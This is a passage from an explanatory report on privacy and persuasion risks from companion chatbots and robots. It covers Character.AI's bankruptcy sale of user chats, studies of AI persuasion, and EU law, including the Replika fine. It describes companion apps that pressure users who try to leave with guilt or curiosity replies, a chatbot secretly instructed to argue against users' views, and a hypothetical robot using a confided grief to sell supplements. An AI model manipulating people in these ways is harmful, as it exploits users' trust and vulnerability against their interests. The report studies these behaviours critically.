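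A company can try to avoid the procedure by pointing to a privacy policy that allows data transfers. The genetic-testing company 23andMe argued in 2025 that it needed no ombudsman for this reason, according to Mondaq's *23andMe bankruptcy update*, but it got one anyway. Still, the rule gives companies a reason to promise little. Embodied told its customers that their data would pass to any buyer, so an ombudsman might not have been mandatory even if it had sold the data through a bankruptcy court. A company that simply winds itself up may never appear before a bankruptcy judge.

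The law's definition of personal information is also outdated. It covers names, addresses, phone numbers, card numbers and other details that would let someone identify or contact a customer. An account of an eating disorder is far more private than an address, but it fits this definition poorly. The definition also covers only what people provide when obtaining something for personal, family or household use. What employees told a wellbeing robot in a meeting room might not qualify, because their employer obtained the robot.

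### What Character.AI had promised

Character.AI told users in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration," as Constantin (2026) reports in *42 attorneys general fight Character.AI's plan to auction users' chats*. Another clause, in the copy kept by ConductAtlas, allowed the company to "disclose certain information" in connection with a merger or asset sale. The company argued that the policy already permitted the transfer.

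The US Trustee disagreed, calling the policy "ambiguous" in a filing of 27 October and asking for an ombudsman, as Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. It noted that the company had updated the policy on 1 July, while already trying to sell its assets, and wanted a record of what earlier versions contained and how users had learned of the changes. The bankruptcy rule depends on the policy in force on the day of filing, so a company that expects bankruptcy could loosen its policy a few months beforehand. What someone confided to a chatbot in 2024 under one set of terms would then be up for sale under another.

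The chatbots also promised users privacy. According to the US Trustee, one told users who asked about privacy that it wouldn't share their conversations "without your explicit permission". In tests by consumer groups, a character posing as a therapist promised that everything would stay "just between you and me", as Jones (2026) recounts in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*. Eiliko gave its owner a similar assurance. A lawyer could argue that the written policy overrides what a character says.

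Judge Brendan Shannon at first only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). He later ordered that one be appointed, and the US Trustee named Lucy Thomson on 18 November. According to North Carolina's attorney general, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), she is to report on privacy problems and propose protections before any sale goes through.

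### The bidder and the 42 attorneys general

On 14 November Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before, as lead bidder for its app and user data, with an offer of $10 million. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contract the two companies signed two days later. In it, Character.AI made statements about users' consent and the protection of minors, but these expired when the sale closed. The buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules for after the sale. The contract depended on a court order that would let the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties", free the buyer from liability for earlier conversations and impose no duties it had not agreed to.

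Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. By their count, it covered the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to minors. The records included IP addresses and risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to users it flagged. Some users had discussed self-harm or suicidal thoughts with "therapist" characters. The attorneys general argued that the buyer would be free to ignore the old privacy policy and users' requests to delete their data. They asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data, and the models trained on it, from the sale.

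According to *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026), the Consumer Federation of America warned that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit the chats. The contract didn't describe or rule out any such plan.

Some of the suspicion eased when Character.AI disclosed that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was backing the bidder. The US Trustee and the ombudsman then withdrew their objections, and the judge approved it as lead bidder, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The approval allowed it to open the bidding but did not settle what the winner could do with the data.

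### The auction result

Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a separate licence to some of the technology for $20 million. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), gives the clearest account of what would happen to users' data.

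| Asset | Where it would go |
|---|---|
| Website, apps, brand and AI models | Smirks and Pangs |
| Adults' accounts, characters and chat histories | Smirks and Pangs |
| Accounts of users under 18 and their associated data | Not to Smirks and Pangs; no other destination announced |
| Non-exclusive licence to certain technology | Disney, without the app or the chats |

As of 5 December, the court has not approved either sale. Judge Shannon will consider them on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete them around the end of the month.

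Leaving out minors' accounts is a real concession, and apparently a late one, since the attorneys general were still protesting about children's chats on 30 November. But it only protects users the company knows are under 18. Kentucky's attorney general has accused Character.AI of lacking meaningful age checks, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General files lawsuit against Character.AI*. If that is right, the account of a 14-year-old who gave a false birth date would be transferred as an adult's. The announcement doesn't mention deleting the excluded data, which would stay with the bankrupt company for the moment.

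The AI models are a further problem because Character.AI states in its own documentation that it trains them on users' conversations. Even if the buyer never receives minors' chats, it may receive models that those chats helped to build. Jones points out that the Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to destroy such models before, including those that WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, built from children's data collected through its Kurbo programme. Destroying Character.AI's models would take away much of what the creditors have to sell and might end the service for its adult users. As a less drastic first step, the judge could have the ombudsman examine the records that Character.AI told the buyer it had of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied.

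### Whether consent passes to a buyer

Character.AI says that it isn't selling user data "to a data buyer". Smirks and Pangs will run the platform, and the chats are moving so that people can keep using their accounts. Character.AI has a good argument, since companies often change hands and people don't usually choose a companion based on who owns it. If Octave had bought the shares of Character Technologies, the company that runs Character.AI, hardly anyone would have said that users must consent again.

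However, a company is still bound by its promises after its shares are sold, and its customers can still sue it for breaking them. The November contract was designed to transfer the chats to a different company without those obligations. Someone who agreed to confide under certain limits has not agreed to have those limits removed, even if she accepted that the company might one day be sold.

The policy's wording also doesn't support such a broad transfer. It permits the disclosure of "certain information" during a sale without specifying which information or what the recipient may do with it. An ordinary user would probably not take the phrase to mean two years of conversations with a therapist character. She also couldn't have considered whether to trust Smirks and Pangs, which didn't exist until 13 November. European law is stricter, because consent under the GDPR is informed only if people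 know at least who controls the data and for what purpose.

A woman who returns to a character she has talked to for a year presumably wants it to remember her. Her consent seems to cover only a buyer of the company who continues the same service under the same limits. Using her chats to choose advertisements would need a new agreement.

Even this modest version doesn't cover everybody. Character.AI has about 12 million monthly users worldwide, but about 19 million American accounts, not counting those of minors. At least 7 million of these accounts must be idle in any given month, unless many people use several. The owners of idle accounts gain nothing when the buyer receives their chats, and many have probably forgotten the chats exist. Robots would add bystanders to this group. A neighbour whose voice is in the archive never consented to the original company's recording, so the company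 has no consent to pass on to the buyer.

### The creditors and the continuing users

Creditors in such cases include suppliers, employees and people the company has harmed. At least seven families have sued Character.AI over suicides or damage to users' mental health. Any compensation still owed to them may depend partly on how much the company's assets sell for. The auction raised more than three times the opening offer, and the buyer may have paid more because the platform was working and came with its users' histories.

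A family whose child used Moxie could also be one of Embodied's creditors. Embodied said that if it sold the company or its assets, it would try to prioritise refunds for families who had bought a robot in the previous 30 days. Parents who had just spent $800 on a Christmas present therefore had a financial interest in a sale that would also have passed on other children's transcripts.

People who still use a service also have a strong interest in keeping it running. Character.AI's customers spend an average of two hours a day on the platform, and some would be deeply upset to lose a familiar character. If Moxie's maker had found a buyer, children's robots would have kept talking. Anyone proposing a rule that puts privacy above everything would have to justify it to these users as well.

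Jones wants the court to pause the sale of Character.AI's data and models until it knows how the company built them. That would be the careful course, but the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy. At that rate, a three-month pause could use up about as much money as the buyer is paying in cash. Any remedy is more likely to be adopted if most of it can be carried out after the sale.

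### Deletion, fresh consent and limits on the buyer

If a service ends and nobody takes it over, the company should automatically delete its user data, which no longer benefits any user except those who want a copy. Deletion is hard to ensure because a company has the least money and the fewest staff in its last weeks. Regulators could require makers of companion robots to pay an independent auditor in advance. The auditor would check that the data is gone from the servers of the company and its suppliers, then publish a dated certificate. Families suing over a death may need the chats as evidence, so a court would have to preserve those separately.

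If a buyer continues the service, deleting everything would hurt the people who still use it. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that customers should at least have to opt in before their data goes to the buyer. Asking millions of people before the sale would be slow, but the buyer could take over the platform with the old chats locked. Users would decide on their next visit whether to unlock their chats, and an outside custodian would delete whatever remained locked after, say, six months. This would deal with the idle accounts without much burden on a buyer that only wants to run the platform. If a buyer resisted, the judge would have reason to ask why it wanted the idle accounts.

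Fresh consent is a weak safeguard because people attached to a character or robot will agree to almost anything to keep it. Mozilla made a similar complaint about Moxie, which stopped working if parents withdrew their consent. The buyer should therefore ask for consent to keep the history, and ask separately if it also wants to use it for training or advertising. Users who refuse the second request should lose nothing. For a child's robot, the buyer would have to ask a parent.

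Limits on the buyer protect users who never read the question. The sale of 23andMe is the best recent model. Its founder, Anne Wojcicki, bought the company back for $305 million through her TTAM Research Institute, which promised additional privacy protections, according to Privacy Daily's *Nearly 20 States Bless 23andMe Sale After New Buyer Announced* (2025). Several states dropped their objections once the proposed court order included privacy terms. Privacy Daily's *More States Signal Their Approval of 23andMe Sale* (2025) reported that Delaware still thought the sale might violate its genetic privacy laws but decided not to oppose it. A court could enforce the terms because they were in an order, not just a press release.

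Smirks and Pangs is a less reassuring buyer, since it has no history of looking after anybody's data. It says it is committed to maintaining Character.AI's privacy standards, and the judge could hold it to that by writing the old policy, users' deletion rights and a ban on selling the chats separately into the sale order. The buyer might walk away if the final contract still lets it refuse duties it hasn't agreed to. Inside Privacy's *Texas AG objections to transfer of personal data* recounts how the dating site PlentyOfFish dropped its bid for a bankrupt rival with 43 million members after Texas objected to the transfer of their data. But Character.AI has a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, so insisting on privacy terms would not necessarily leave the creditors with nothing. The order should also bind any later owner of the chats, because the platform was losing millions of dollars a month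 and its new owner could fail too.

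## Using what people confided to persuade them later

Anyone who holds recordings of people's past conversations with a robot can use them to decide what to show or say to those people. This is a form of personalised persuasion, which means choosing a message or its timing based on what the sender knows about the individual recipient. The company that made the recordings can do this, and so can whoever acquires them if it goes bankrupt.

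A companion robot could use what people confide in it to sell them things later. For example, a woman might tell her robot that she hasn't been able to sleep since her sister's death. This reveals a need and a weak point, and the robot's software stores a note of it. Two months later, the robot's maker starts earning commission on a sleep supplement, and the robot suggests it to her at two in the morning, when it hears her moving about. Because she has come to trust the robot, she doesn't question the suggestion as she would a stranger's.

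People reveal vulnerabilities to robots, and companies store them. Lonelier participants gave Pepper longer answers, and Energize Lab's servers held a note that Lucy "currently feels isolated". It is less certain that a message persuades better when it is tailored to such a note, or that trust in a machine lowers people's resistance to persuasion. Most experiments on these questions concern chatbots and politics, so their results may not fully apply to a robot selling supplements.

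### What personal data add to an argument

The best-known study is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people each debated either another person or GPT-4 online for ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the conditions, the opponent received information on the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement before and after the debate.

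When GPT-4 had those facts, the odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2 per cent higher than when the opponent was a person without them. This means GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human debater 64.4 per cent of the time, leaving out ties. If the two were equally persuasive, the odds of GPT-4 being the better one would be 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. Raising those odds by 81.2 per cent makes them 1.812 to 1, and 1.812 ÷ 2.812 is 0.644.

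That figure compares a machine that has personal data with a person who has none, so it can't show how much the data contributed. That requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the data. The original article reported a significant difference between the two, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in *Author Correction* (2026) that this was due to a calculation error. The odds were 48.7 per cent higher with the data, but the margin of error ran from 2.9 per cent lower to 127.6 per cent higher (p = 0.07), so the data may have helped a lot or not at all. Human debaters who received the same six facts did no better than those who didn't.

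A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), narrows the range. In its three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. The study tested three ways of personalising the arguments. The first gave the model the person's starting opinion and their written reasons for it. The second trained models on earlier conversations together with the participants' opinions, reasons and nine further details, such as age and party. The third used software that chose, from several possible replies, the one it predicted would most persuade that person.

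Personalisation moved opinion by an extra 0.43 points on average on a 100-point scale, and no method of personalising added more than one point. By comparison, a model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by about 8 points, and telling it to focus on facts and evidence added more than 2 points.

This is good evidence about political arguments but weaker evidence about confidences. A person's reasons for opposing a tax are useful in a debate with her about it, but they don't reveal what she is afraid of. She had also written them down for a survey minutes earlier.

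Personal data may also matter more in selling than in politics. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages that ChatGPT fitted to people's psychological profiles had more influence than generic ones, including on how much people were willing to pay. But a robot maker would usually have to infer such a profile from conversation, and chatbots are not yet known to judge personality well. A pitch fitted to the wrong personality might do worse than a generic one.

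### Persuasion without a profile

AI can be very persuasive without knowing anything about the person it is talking to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had weeks of notice, paid time to prepare and a chance to win £1,000. The models still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

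In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with a model or a professional canvasser. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the model raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

Hackenburg and colleagues didn't vary how much the models knew about anyone, so neither result depends on stored records of what people confided. The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they deliver, about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited a model to short messages at human speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters with extra coaching.

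A robot that speaks is under much the same limit. The unrestricted models wrote 294 words at a time, which would take about two minutes to say aloud, and few people would listen to a household robot for that long. A robot would therefore probably persuade less in one conversation than a text chatbot can. That is only mildly reassuring, because a robot as persuasive as a debating champion would still be very good at selling things.

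The models' effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. But a companion robot lives with its owner, so it could repeat the message every week.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this kind of gradual persuasion. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their views on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an unmodified version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

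Eight weeks of covert argument shifted support for paying everyone $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect. The one open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a more sensitive index of three questions, the covert effect was just detectable at 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

The chatbot seldom had an opportunity to argue about basic income. It raised the subject in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten participants in the covert group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Among people who did, Velez and colleagues estimate that the chatbot's passing remarks had an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

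A companion robot would have less trouble finding openings to persuade. Most people rarely talk about economic policy, but a woman who sleeps badly may mention her sleep every morning. In an earlier test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to present it favourably to some of them. The attitudes of that group shifted by 0.168 standard deviations compared with people who received a balanced account, and 0.101 of that remained three weeks later. Hidden persuasion can therefore have a noticeable effect when the conversation is already about the relevant subject.

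People who used the covert version found it slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The risk of losing customers may restrain a chatbot company whose customers can switch in a minute. It would probably restrain a robot maker less, since its customers have paid hundreds of dollars and some have grown fond of the machine.

### Memory and trust

Of these experiments, only Salvi's and the 2025 one by Hackenburg and colleagues isolated the effect of personal data, by varying the personal data given to the AI and keeping everything else the same. Neither used anything the participants had confided in an earlier conversation.

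Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closer. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version started each day with no information from earlier conversations, another received summaries of them, and a third had a profile based on a long questionnaire.

People felt closer to the chatbot as the week went on, but giving it a memory of them did not increase this closeness or make them more willing to accept impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. However, they accepted more plausible suggestions from the version with memory, and the number of personal details they gave it rose faster from day to day. These two findings came from exploratory analyses that did not correct for multiple tests, so they might be due to chance. If they are real, memory would be useful to a persuader, because most successful sales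 pitches are plausible.

That chatbot was meant to help, however. No AI in these studies took something painful that a person had confided and used it against her interests weeks later. An ethics committee would probably refuse to allow such an experiment, so direct evidence may be slow to arrive. These studies didn't use robots either. The treasure hunt with iCub did, but it couldn't show whether knowing people's answers to personal questions had helped the robot persuade them to gamble.

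The evidence that trust lowers resistance is also weak. Covert persuasion had a larger effect on participants who already trusted the chatbot built by Velez and colleagues than on those who didn't (0.060 standard deviations compared with 0.021), but a difference that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.38). Participants had also used the chatbot for only a month, in paid tasks on a website, which is a poor guide to how people respond to a companion robot they can live with for years.

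So the full chain, from an owner confiding in a robot to a purchase they later regret, is plausible but unproven. Each message may well have only a small effect, but a company could still find it worthwhile because it can send millions of messages at almost no cost and keep the ones that sell. The most vulnerable users might also respond much more strongly than the average participant, which an average result would not show.

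### Apps that make it hard to say goodbye

Some companion apps already put emotional pressure on their users, and this takes little personal data. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when a user tries to leave. They held short conversations with six popular apps using messages written by GPT-4o, said goodbye 200 times on each app and classified the replies.

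Five of the apps answered with some kind of emotional pressure in an average of 37.4 per cent of cases. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.AI and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which its maker runs as a public benefit corporation to support wellbeing, never did this. Apps built on language models can evidently avoid such pressure.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six responses. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read similar exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

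| The companion's reply to a goodbye | Average time people stayed | Messages they sent | Wish to give up the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
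| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. The promise of one more thing made them curious, and the pushier replies made them angry, so some stayed just long enough to object. Many stayed out of politeness. Of 250 people whose continued conversations the researchers read, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

The most effective reply was also the safest for the company, because people who read it were no more inclined to give up the app than those who read a neutral farewell. Market pressure may therefore eliminate clumsy tactics but leave effective ones in use.

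A third experiment found that the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. Familiarity wasn't necessary, at least for a trick that relies on curiosity, but it might matter more for one that relies on guilt. For example, a robot that knew its owner had lost a sister could lower its head and voice and say that it, too, was afraid of being left alone.

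### Advertising chosen from AI conversations

In advertising, companies openly use people's conversations with AI to influence them later. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's text and voice conversations with its AI features to personalise the posts and advertisements they see. Someone who chats about hiking might see advertisements for boots. The company began doing this in most regions.

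Meta says it doesn't choose which advertisements to show people based on conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. The list closely resembles the GDPR's special categories and leaves a similar gap. Insomnia presumably counts as health, but loneliness, divorce and debt are not on the list, and those are the kind of things people tell a companion.

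Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune that the policy already covers conversations held through Meta's Ray-Ban Display smart glasses. It also affects people who never use the AI. Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* describes a clause under which Facebook records what others tell Meta's AI about a user. For example, Facebook could record that a woman is divorced because her brother mentioned it to the AI, even if she kept it to herself.

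OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, labelled advertisements appear below the chatbot's answers on the Free and Go plans and don't influence those answers. The company doesn't show them to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18, and it doesn't give users' chats to advertisers. If a user has turned on personalisation, OpenAI can use her past chats and stored memories to help select advertisements. She can turn personalisation off, delete the advertising data or accept tighter usage limits to avoid advertisements.

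OpenAI also keeps advertisements away from conversations about personal health, mental health and politics. But this rule covers where an advertisement appears, and the company doesn't explain on the same page whether it can use what a user said about her health last week to help select the advertisement beside a recipe today. Meta's exclusion is stronger as written, because it limits what the company may use a topic for.

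Such rules can also change quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI began to allow some health and finance advertising, and it had changed its advertising rules four times since March, according to Southern's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026). By October, advertisers could upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers to reach particular ChatGPT users, according to tests by 404 Media reported in Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026). OpenAI requires at least 25,000 matches before an advertiser can target a list, which prevents anyone from singling out one bereaved customer this way, but a large chain of funeral homes might have enough matches to target its customers as a group.

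In Europe, OpenAI's privacy policy relies on consent as the legal basis for personalised advertisements and on the company's legitimate interest for generic ones, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *ChatGPT-Werbung*. OpenAI has therefore accepted that it needs European users' consent before using their old conversations to advertise to them. Article 21 of the GDPR also lets people stop the use of their data for direct marketing at any time, without giving a reason.

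Answers and advertisements would be much harder to keep separate on a robot. ChatGPT can put a labelled box below its reply, but a robot without a screen would have to speak the advertisement, in the same voice it used to console its owner the night before. The maker could use a different voice for advertisements or announce each one in advance. Having no spoken advertising would be simpler, and Utah already limits advertising by mental-health chatbots.

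### A reminder or a sales pitch

Influence that draws on personal data can be good. ElliQ reminds its owner to take her pills, and most people would call that help. It is still help if the robot learns that she ignores reminders before breakfast and reminds her afterwards instead. This is personalised persuasion, since the robot uses data about her to choose its timing, and she would very likely be glad of it.

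Some philosophers distinguish acceptable from unacceptable influence by whether it is concealed. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum describe manipulation as hidden influence that subverts a person's power to decide for herself. This suggests testing whether the influence would still work if the robot explained it honestly. A robot could tell a user that it waited until after breakfast to remind her about her pills because she usually takes them then. But it would sell far fewer supplements if it admitted that it chose that moment to recommend them because she was tired and missed her sister, and that its maker earned a commission.

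The test catches a lot, but open persuasion can still be powerful. In the study by Velez and colleagues, the openly persuasive conversation was ten times as effective as the covert campaign. When a companion says "I exist solely for you" to someone trying to leave, the attempt to cause guilt is obvious, yet people still stayed longer than after a neutral farewell. Transparency should be a minimum requirement, but a robot can meet it and still behave badly.

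An alternative test is whether the influence serves the user's own goals. The pill reminder does if she wants to take the pills, but the plea to stay doesn't if she has just said she is going to bed. This test explains most people's reactions better than concealment does. But somebody has to decide what her goals are. Caregivers can set goals for an ElliQ user, and a daughter's idea of enough exercise may differ from her mother's. A company could reason that the bereaved woman wants to sleep, so an advertisement for a supplement serves her goal. To be of much use, the test has to refer to goals she has stated or confirmed, and probably also to the means she would accept.

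If a woman has told a robot about her late sister, the robot might later say, "Your sister would have wanted you to take your tablets." The robot hides nothing, the remark may be true, and she does want to take them. Many people would still find it wrong, because she confided in the robot for comfort and it is now using her grief to persuade her. A close friend might be forgiven for saying it once, but it would be cruel coming from a machine that can calculate when she is saddest and say it every day.

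In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), the legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose that companies should owe a duty of loyalty to people who trust them with their information. A company would have to act in those people's best interests, even over its own gain, when it uses the information or designs the product. The team behind the robot ElliQ adopted a similar commitment, but the company made it only to itself and can change it.

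For confidences, loyalty has a practical advantage over the other tests because nobody has to prove that a message changed someone's mind. That would be difficult, since experimenters have found it hard to isolate the effect of personal data. A court would ask whether the company used what the user had confided for a purpose that conflicted with her interests. By that standard, the pill reminder is fine, but the supplement is suspect once the robot's maker takes a commission, however politely the robot brings it up. Loyalty is also a sensible standard in a case that is hard for the test based on the user's own goals, because it allows a robot to try to dissuade someone who says she wants to die.

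The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen argued against a similar idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They pointed out that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and that a company that sells advertising makes money by influencing the people it would owe loyalty to. A court might have to either weaken the duty of loyalty until it meant little or outlaw the business. The objection is strongest against companies like Meta. A robot maker funded by subscriptions has a smaller conflict of interest, but it still profits when owners feel unable to cancel.

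A duty of loyalty could also become an excuse for paternalism. A company that must serve its users' best interests may start deciding what those interests are, for example by pressing an 80-year-old man to drink less whisky. Limiting the duty mainly to prohibitions can avoid this. The company may not use what people confide to sell them things, prolong conversations or discourage them from leaving, and it may use confidences to change a user's habits only if the user specifically asks.

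### What the EU's AI Act bans

European law already prohibits some of this. Besides emotion recognition at work, Article 5 of the AI Act bans two kinds of harmful influence.

The ban on manipulation covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The ban applies even if the company did not intend these effects.

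The ban on exploiting vulnerability applies even without a deceptive technique. It covers a system that exploits a weakness due to someone's age, disability or specific social or economic situation, and distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

Most of the cases in this section would probably fall below the harm threshold. Neither forty seconds of unwanted conversation nor the price of a bottle of pills is a significant harm. Persuading someone to stop her prescribed medicine or hand over her savings would be. The act's preamble says that harm may build up over time, so a companion that kept a lonely man talking until three every morning might eventually meet the threshold. The preamble also says that common and legitimate commercial practices, including lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

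The European Commission's guidelines interpret one listed vulnerability, a "specific social or economic situation", to include poverty and, in some cases, temporary problems such as unemployment or heavy debt. They exclude loneliness, on the ground that anyone can experience it, which leaves a surprising gap for companion robots. An 84-year-old may be protected if the robot exploits a weakness that comes with her age, but Lucy, who is 52 and isolated, apparently isn't protected by this ban. The guidelines accept that exploiting loneliness could still fall under the ban on manipulation.

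An older law, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005), may be more useful to her. It prohibits aggressive selling that is likely to change an average consumer's decision about a product, even if it causes no significant harm. Under Article 9, courts must consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the customer's judgement. A robot that offers a supplement to a grieving woman at two in the morning fits that description fairly well. But the directive applies only to commerce, so it would not help if the robot were trying to change her vote.

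Under either law, someone has to find out what the robot has been saying. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion must show up in a chatbot's replies, so outsiders can look for it by comparing answers to the same prompts. If the robot remembers what people tell it, testers would also have to confide in it first. A regulator could buy two robots, tell one about a sister's death and sleeping badly, talk to the other only about the weather, and record what each recommends over the next six months.

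## The Replika decision and rules written for AI companions

One regulator has examined, purpose by purpose, how the companion app Replika uses data. Replika, made by the San Francisco company Luka, lets people talk by text or voice to a virtual friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. It has no body, so the case doesn't cover a robot's moving camera or its recording of visitors to a home. But people confide in both apps and robots, and the GDPR applies to their stored conversations in the same way.

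### From the block to the fine

On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing the data of people in Italy, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Replika can't reply without processing what its user says, so Luka blocked the app in Italy for adults as well as children. In June the Garante agreed to lift the order if Luka met six conditions, including a clearer privacy policy, an age check at registration and an easy way for users to have their data deleted.

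Two years later, in its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the Garante found that Luka's practices, as they stood on the day of the block, had broken the GDPR's rules on legal basis, transparency and age checks. The authority announced a €5 million fine in a press release that May.

Luka answered the authority's early questions at length, but when the authority formally accused it in February 2024, the company submitted no defence and didn't ask for a hearing. *Italy's data watchdog fines AI company Replika's developer $5.6 million* (Pollina, 2025) reports that Luka also did not immediately respond to Reuters when the fine became public. According to the authority's website, an appeal is pending, so a court could still overturn the decision.

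Luka contested the Garante's jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, a company with a main office in the EU deals mostly with one lead authority, in the country where that office is. Luka said it had staff in the Netherlands involved in decisions about data, which would have made the Dutch authority the lead. But it supplied no company name, address or registration, and in its own terms it described itself as a Delaware company operating in San Francisco. The Garante therefore handled the case itself. A robot start-up that sells into Europe from California or Shenzhen, with no European office, could face a separate investigation in every country where it has customers.

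### What Luka had told its users

Replika's privacy policy at the time of the block gave three grounds for using people's data: Luka needed it to provide the service, the user had consented, or the company was "otherwise authorized to do so under the data protection laws". The policy didn't connect any of these grounds to a particular use. It also didn't mention that Luka used material from conversations to improve its language model, or give a legal basis for doing so.

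Luka later produced an impact assessment that separated running the chatbot from developing the model and gave a legal basis for each. The authority did not find it persuasive, because the document was undated and so couldn't show that Luka had identified those bases before the block. Users also never see an internal assessment, so it couldn't inform them.

Other parts of the policy were missing or misleading. It was only in English, although Luka offered the app in Italy. In it, Luka told children under 13 not to submit data but didn't explain that the service was for adults only, so a 15-year-old could have concluded that she was allowed to use it. The policy also gave no retention period. When the authority asked about this, Luka answered that it kept data for as long as it deemed reasonably necessary to give users a "safe, enjoyable and successful experience", which could mean almost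 any length of time.

By February 2024 Luka had rewritten the policy to give a basis for each use. This corrected the policy from then on but didn't undo the earlier breach. The authority gave the company thirty days to fix the remaining problems, including the missing retention period and the lack of an Italian version.

### Why each purpose needs its own legal basis

Each legal basis sets a different test for the company and gives the user different rights. If the company relies on a contract, it must need the data to provide the service the user asked for. If it relies on consent, she can withdraw it. If it relies on a legitimate interest, she can object, and the company must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. If a policy lists every basis for every use of data, the user cannot tell which rights she has and a regulator cannot apply the test.

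Suppose the robot that a woman told about her sister's death chats with her, stores what she said and shows her advertisements, and that its maker trains its next model on their conversations. Under the GDPR, the maker would have to justify these uses of her data roughly as follows.

| Use of her remark | Most likely basis | What the maker must show | What she can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying to it | Contract | It can't reply without processing the remark | Stop talking to the robot |
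| Remembering it next week | Contract, if she bought a robot that remembers; otherwise consent | Memory is part of what she paid for, or she agreed to it | Ask for deletion, or withdraw consent |
| Training the next model | Legitimate interest or consent | Its interest outweighs hers, or she agreed to this use | Object, or withdraw consent |
| Choosing advertisements | Consent | She agreed freely and could have refused | Withdraw consent at any time |

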